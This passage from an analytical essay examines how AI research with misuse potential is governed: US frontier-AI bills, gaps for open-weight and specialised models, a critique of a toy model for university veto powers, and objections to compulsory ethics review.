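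However, the commerce secretary's power has a high threshold. An assessor might show that a model gives substantial help to poisoners but not that a catastrophe is imminent. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could dispute what counts as a failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticised the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. American biology policy is stronger on this point because insiders can sue over false statements.

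The dispute over state law has eased. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included a three-year override of state laws on how companies develop models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it harmful on balance. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which removes his main objection.

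Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without approval, so a company that refused to take part could not sell its model. An IRB has similar power over a drug trial. But approval would mean little if the examination were poor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem with an earlier blueprint that included a compulsory review. The review would bind companies only as far as CAISI, the federal testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An overloaded regulator would have to delay models or approve them without proper examination. The institute also suggests that, with only about five leading laboratories, government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

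The SAFE AI Act would come closest to bank supervision because government evaluators would work inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The institute considers liability the hardest part of such a system to work out, though it would give the other duties consequences. This liability would probably do less about deliberate misuse, where a model does what a malicious user asked. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

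### Models that these rules leave out

All three proposals, like SB 53 and the AI Act's strictest duties, focus on the most advanced general models. A company can keep such a model for its own use, and a rule that applies at release, such as the MONITOR Act's, would presumably not cover it. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

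Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger gap in the American system. The White House testing framework, completed on 4 August, leaves them out, according to the trade publication Forkast. Forkast gives the example of Evo 2, a publicly available genome model, and notes that generative AI can now compose viral genomes. Open-weight models need an early review more than most because nobody can recall a downloaded model, while the government can ask a company to restrict one that runs on the company's own computers. The AI Act does cover open-weight models with systemic risk.

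Almost none of these measures apply to small, specialised models. The software in the toxic-molecule experiment was neither general-purpose nor expensive to train. If Collaborations Pharmaceuticals repeated the experiment today, neither the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models nor any American measure on frontier AI would require it to ask for a review.

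## Arguments and models: why voluntary review fails, and the case against compulsion

The people running a small AI project like the toxic-molecule experiment still decide for themselves whether it goes ahead. Critics expect this to fail because too many people share the responsibility, careful institutions lose ground to careless ones, and paperwork replaces action. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes all three arguments and concludes that institutions need the power to veto harmful uses of research. The paper is mainly about military AI, but most of its reasoning would apply to other kinds of misuse.

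### Why voluntary review might fail

A university AI project may involve researchers, a funder, a technology transfer office (which licenses inventions to companies) and eventually a buyer. Each influences what happens to the results, but according to Sahoo and colleagues, none has both the authority and the obligation to stop a harmful use, so each can blame the others afterwards. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones asks who can notice a risk and whether that person has the means to act on it. In the KEF system, the people who can notice a risk and those who can act on it are usually different. The researcher knows the project, the committee knows how to assess misuse, and only the employer can stop the work.

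The argument about competition is that a university loses out if it turns down military money or restricts its licences, because a less careful rival collects the grant. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. They took the opponent's previous behaviour into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. But this was an idealised race, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI development assume a winner-takes-all contest, although development need not be one. Developers can also share safety benchmarks or test each other's systems. Academic groups do compete to publish first, but the runner-up can usually still publish something, so the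 pressure is probably weaker than in the experiment.

The third problem, which Sahoo and colleagues call "laundering", is that an institution documents that it has considered the ethics of a project instead of changing its decision. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of AI ethics guidelines and concluded that they mostly had no effect on what developers decided. He also warned that such guidelines give legislators the impression that binding law is unnecessary. The EU has since passed the AI Act despite such guidelines, although the Act largely exempts research.

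The audit of attack programs fits the laundering argument, since most teams that acknowledged dual use reported no concrete countermeasure. Nishi and colleagues' interviews with three researchers whose papers had received ethics flags also fit it. One researcher rewrote the introduction and abstract after rejection, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip. In at least one of the review histories that Nishi's team read, the ethics flag did little to hurt the paper, since the reviewer who raised the concern gave it a higher score than the reviewers who did not.

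However, these flags came from a compulsory process at a conference that can reject papers. *EthicAlly* (2025) summarises critics of compulsory ethics review in the social sciences, who also complain that it reduces ethical thinking to a "tick box exercise". Making review compulsory therefore does not by itself stop paperwork from replacing action.

### The toy model at its default values

Sahoo and colleagues turn their three arguments into what they call a toy mathematical model. They label its parameters "magic numbers", so nobody should read the results as estimates. Working through the model still shows which conclusions follow from the argument and which ones they assumed.

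#### Shared responsibility

The first formula gives the "enforceability" of responsibility in a chain of n actors as α^(n−1)/n, where α is the probability that each additional actor coordinates with the rest. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, enforceability is 0.95^5/6, or about 0.13, compared with 1 for a single decision-maker.

Most of that loss comes from the division by six. Even if the actors coordinated perfectly, the result would be only 0.17, because the formula splits responsibility equally among them. The result reverses if any of the six could stop a dangerous project alone. If each would do so independently with a probability of 13%, the chance that at least one would stop it is about 57%, and adding more people would raise it further. Whether a long chain is dangerous depends on whether its members need each other's agreement to act. Real chains are mixed, since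 a funder can withhold money without anyone's agreement, while a KEF has no power to stop a project.

#### Competition

In the second part, each institution chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, while its rivals show an average restraint r̄. Its payoff is

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

The first term is the advantage from taking work that more restrained rivals turn down, the second is the prestige of behaving ethically, and the third is the loss from restraint. The defaults are β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6.

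The best choice of r is where the derivative with respect to r is zero: −βr̄ + γ − 2κr = 0, so r = (γ − βr̄)/(2κ). If all institutions are alike, r equals r̄, and the equilibrium is γ/(2κ + β) = 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. Institutions left to themselves therefore show 15% of the maximum restraint.

Competition explains less of this than the argument suggests. Without competition (β = 0), restraint would still be only 0.25, because the disadvantages of holding back outweigh the prestige it brings. The formula also implies that an institution chooses 0.25 if its rivals show no restraint, and zero if their restraint is 0.375 or more. Careless rivals thus make an institution more careful, which contradicts the argument that they push careful institutions to lower their standards. This result also fits badly with the race experiment, in which unsafe behaviour tended to be reciprocal.

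The payoff does support another part of the case for compulsion. If every institution must adopt the same level of restraint, each one's payoff becomes 1.1r − 1.4r², which peaks at about 0.22 when restraint is about 0.39, compared with 0.13 at the voluntary equilibrium. Institutions that would never hold back that far alone could therefore welcome a rule that bound all of them, though not one requiring full restraint, which would give each of them −0.3.

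This calculation also leaves out the cost of enforcement. The model's default values include a shared cost of 0.2 for enforced governance, which would more than cancel the gain of about 0.08 if it were subtracted from each payoff. They also include a coefficient of 0.7 for prestige from research quality under a veto, which might restore the gain. Neither number appears in the printed equations, so the model does not show whether institutions would be better off with a veto.

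#### What the veto does in the model

The last part combines the other two. Harm starts at 100, and the share prevented is D × enforceability × restraint, where D is the level of ethics review and documentation, from 0 to 1. When there is a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set enforceability to 1 and restraint to the level the veto enforces.

| Level of review (D) | Veto | Restraint | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
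| 0 (default) | No | 0.15 | 100 |
| 0 (default) | Yes | Any level | 100 |
| 1 | No | 0.15 | 98.1 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 (default) | 100 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 (chosen for illustration) | 20 |

At the default values, the veto prevents no harm, because the default level of review is zero. In the last row it prevents 80%, but only because the level of restraint is set to 0.8. The veto's success is an assumption of the model, so the model can illustrate the claim that vetoes work but cannot test it. A test would have to allow for a committee that overlooks a dangerous project or blocks a harmless one, and for a team that posts its code before the committee meets.

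*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models how two companies respond to a safety rule. One builds a general AI model, the other adapts it for a particular use, and they share the profits. If the regulator sets a low minimum safety standard for the second company, the first may cut its own investment in safety and leave the second to do the minimum. The product can then be less safe than it would be without a rule. In some cases, though, a well-chosen standard makes the product safer and both companies better off. This is only a model, and it is about companies, but a rule could backfire in the same way at a university if researchers stopped thinking about misuse because a committee now had to, and the committee only checked that the form was complete.

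### Who should answer for misuse

DFG and Leopoldina have held since 2014 that the law can only partly cover the risks of misuse. It can forbid a goal such as developing chemical weapons, regulate a method, or ban an export. But researchers often cannot predict their results, let alone how they will later be used, which is one reason the two organisations prefer self-regulation. This is a strong argument against a statute that tries to list dangerous AI projects in advance, but not against a duty to consult.

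*Addressing the risks of dual use research* (Lev and Keren, 2025) examines the view that scientists alone are responsible for addressing these risks, since they are well placed to see how others could misuse their work. Lev and Keren argue that scientists may not ignore misuse just because knowledge is so valuable, since its value does not always outweigh the risk. But they also think that scientists are prone to mistakes when weighing the risks and benefits of their own research, because of bias and gaps in their knowledge. The precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a serious threat can justify action before the evidence is certain, gives scientists little guidance. Lev and Keren therefore want scientists to share the responsibility with people who are more likely to make an unbiased and complete assessment.

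Salloch reaches a similar conclusion from the sociology of professions. Society lets professions such as medicine govern themselves because their members have specialised knowledge and use it to serve clients and the public. In return, professions discipline members who behave badly. This arrangement works poorly for dual-use risk because the person who misuses a result is usually an outsider whom the profession cannot discipline. Judging the threat also requires knowledge of terrorism and biological warfare, which ethics committees generally lack and security agencies may be unwilling to share. And the scientists on a committee have their own interest in seeing research go ahead.

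Salloch would keep self-governance for training and for advising researchers who notice a problem themselves, and add legal regulation for high-risk fields. Her examples are biomedical, such as reconstructing a lethal virus. A few AI projects might also count as high-risk, but her argument does not justify legal control of machine learning in general.

Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, compare scientists to other special interest groups, which also prefer to regulate themselves. They accept that self-regulation may be practical for publications, but want public funding to be conditional on independent review that includes political, social and biological expertise.

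The opposing view is that ethics committees are the wrong bodies to make the decision. Kolstoe (2021), in *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, argues that funders and institutions should decide which kinds of research go ahead, well before a committee sees a detailed plan. He compares a committee to a journal's peer reviewers, who give an independent opinion while the editor decides. Even in ordinary ethics review, he notes, the employer or sponsor gives final approval, although in practice an unfavourable opinion usually stops a project.

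If Kolstoe is right, an advisory vote is fine in itself, but most KEFs lack an "editor" who has to make a decision after receiving the committee's vote. Compulsion could then mean requiring the institution's leadership to decide, rather than giving the committee a veto.

Committees that do review misuse risk often ask the researchers to write the risk assessment. Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan (2025), in *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results*, observe that this returns part of the responsibility to the researchers, who came to the committee for help. Committee members and funders can defend the practice because the researchers are the best source most committees have, and it ensures that researchers at least try to take responsibility. If everyone involved has done their part with due diligence and somebody misuses the results anyway, those involved are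 left only with "agent regret", the regret a careful driver feels after hitting a child who ran into the road.

That conclusion depends heavily on what due diligence means. Under voluntary review, it is unclear whether a researcher who never consulted anyone has met the standard. A duty to consult would at least set a minimum, but some researchers would then treat the committee's approval as the end of their responsibility.

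Brenneis would back up early risk assessment with checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers file their plans before starting. He stresses self-governance by scientific communities but also gives ethics committees a crucial role, with review procedures tailored to AI and modelled partly on medical research. A committee could compare a registered plan with the code and models that the team later released. However, AI projects can change direction within days. Checklists and registries also don't help with researchers who don't use them, so if these measures stay voluntary, they have the same weakness as the KEFs.

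### A veto over transfer and deployment

The veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose would apply to what is done with research results, such as licensing them to a company or putting them to use. Researchers could still investigate whatever they liked and publish their findings. The proposal borrows this division from other fields. Nuclear non-proliferation rules, for example, restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry.

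Sahoo and colleagues' sample charter for a university creates a committee of eight: three researchers from the faculty, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative can start a case. The committee has 30 days to decide, needs five votes for a veto, and publishes its decision. Researchers can appeal to a separate board that includes outside experts, and the committee reconsiders every veto once a year. The proposal also calls for laws and university rules to protect people who use the veto from retaliation. Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to military and surveillance technology to control such bodies, but this charter would give them at most two of the eight votes.

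The committee could act only on risks defined beforehand, including weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of minorities or political opponents, and breaches of international humanitarian law. In the example for autonomous systems, a project must apply directly to such weapons and also meet one of three conditions:

- a defence agency paid for it
- a defence organisation has approached the researcher about using it
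- the publication explicitly discusses weapons

Such triggers are fairly easy to check, and they protect researchers from a committee that merely dislikes their work. But they would miss a civilian group whose model someone else later adapts for a weapon. The third condition also discourages openness, because a team could avoid meeting it by not warning readers about a possible military use.

A university could enforce the veto through its contracts. A licence for facial-recognition software might forbid mass surveillance of vulnerable groups without the university's approval, require annual reports on how the company uses the software, and allow audits. Funders could bar institutions that ignored their own committees, and online repositories could ask for separate authorisation before anyone deployed a model. These measures give the university some power over a company that needs a licence,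 but very little over somebody who downloads a file anonymously. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that repositories cannot stop people from copying and redistributing what they have downloaded.

This is the main difficulty with the proposal, because posting an AI model online is both a publication and a transfer. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article about American biosecurity policy, notes that controlling the spread of a manuscript is virtually impossible once it is written. A working program is at least as easy to send. Sahoo and colleagues are also inconsistent about publication. Their design principles leave it free, but elsewhere they suggest delaying it until the risk is assessed, and their sample grant condition requires review before publication. The veto would miss the main route to misuse of academic AI if it did not cover the release of code and models, but covering them would remove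 much of its appeal as a measure that does not interfere with research.

### Objections to compulsion

#### Academic freedom

At a panel organised by the Israeli think tank Samuel Neaman Institute (2025), its director, Shimon Marom, argued that dual use is the normal condition of all science. He said ethical foresight should "illuminate, not censor" and warned against using ethics as a political weapon. Many scientists are wary of even mild rules. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions with more than 40 representatives of Swiss research institutions, who considered a formal code of conduct too restrictive but welcomed efforts to raise awareness.

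Salloch replies that the appeal to freedom has limits. Even if freedom is valued for its own sake, the freedom to do one particular experiment is hard to defend against the risk of mass casualties. If it is valued as a means to better science, it often does not require complete openness, since colleagues can frequently confirm a result without every dangerous detail. This argument is convincing for research on a lethal virus but much less so for an ordinary AI project, where the potential harm is smaller and other groups may need the code to check the result.

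German medicine offers a milder precedent. The physicians' professional code, which Salloch quotes, requires doctors to get an ethics committee's advice before doing research that affects a person's mental or physical integrity or uses identifiable data. Outside drug and medical device trials, doctors can then decide for themselves whether to follow that advice. This duty to consult is also the form of compulsion that the German constitution most easily allows.

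Marom's worry about politics is harder to answer. Sahoo and colleagues accept that a government could use a veto to suppress research into its own wrongdoing. They rely on narrow triggers, mixed committees, appeals and public records to prevent this. They also claim that the only alternative to a veto is no constraint at all, but researchers could have a duty to consult a committee that has no veto. A hostile government would gain much less by taking over such a committee.

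#### Lack of expertise

Compulsory review could force researchers to take advice from people who don't understand their work. Salloch cites the bioethicist David Resnik, who would give dual-use questions to separate committees rather than to boards set up to protect human subjects. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* instead proposes supporting the existing committees with compulsory training based on real cases and a national panel they could consult about difficult ones.

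A national panel seems the better investment for AI, since few universities could staff a committee with experts on both language models and toxicology. Compulsion might also help by giving committees enough cases to learn from, although the first groups reviewed would have a bad experience.

#### Dependence on what researchers disclose

Even if researchers must submit "risky" projects, they still decide which projects are risky. According to *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, most oversight resources currently go to research that officials already know might be concerning, although new threats are most likely to come from the fields that get the least attention. AI drug discovery was one of these fields until the toxic-molecule experiment.

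*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends standard screening questions on every application form. These would help when a researcher has overlooked a risk, but not when a researcher lies. To detect a lie, a committee needs another source of information, such as colleagues, who have the right to start a case under the veto charter, or random audits like those in the American biology policy. The committee must still rely partly on researchers, because they know the project best, but it can check some of what they report.

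#### Delay

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that a veto review would take 30 to 60 days, which they consider modest for research that lasts years. Many AI projects are much shorter, and a two-month wait would be a serious delay for them. They also argue that a universal rule would slow everybody equally, but a rule isn't universal if rivals in other countries don't have to follow it.

Stanford's reviews take one to two weeks, which suggests that review can be much faster. Giving most projects a quick check and only the riskiest few a full review would also help. Delay matters less if the team can keep working during the review, as it could if the committee could veto only transfer. The team would then lose time only if it wanted to release something before the committee had finished.

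#### Moving elsewhere

Researchers who dislike a rule can look for another funder, university or country. Authors already take papers with unresolved ethics flags to new conferences, and Sahoo and colleagues concede that national funding conditions work less well without international coordination. Smith and Kamradt-Scott think countries should act anyway. They consider the international community ill-equipped to govern the life sciences and advise Australia to make its own rules.

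The objection is stronger against vetoes than against consultation. Few people would give up a job or a grant to avoid a two-week consultation, but some might do so to save a project that a committee had blocked. The objection also assumes that researchers know they have something to avoid, but the team behind the toxic-molecule experiment did not know this. An AI group can often avoid a funder's rule without moving, by working without a grant.

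#### Loss of candour

People may be less frank with an adviser who can punish them. Williams-Jones warns that treating dual use as an accusation can create "a culture of silence". Conference authors often dropped the concessions they had made to reviewers once their papers were rejected, which also suggests that researchers do not always intend to do what they tell people with power over them.

Some institutions make ethics review advisory partly for such reasons, or at least prefer professional norms to policing. The German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE offers an advisory review board and, according to its *Research and Knowledge Security*, has no inspectors. It asks only that recipients of its funding follow its practice or an equivalent one, and confirm this on request.

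A rule could partly protect candour by penalising researchers who conceal a risk and sparing those who report one. Separating the adviser from the decision-maker, as Kolstoe suggests, would help less, because researchers would know that the advice would reach the decision-maker. But control over funding does not seem to rule out a useful conversation, judging by the Stanford researchers who were willing to repeat the longer exchange with the panel, though they might have felt differently if the panel had ever turned a project down.
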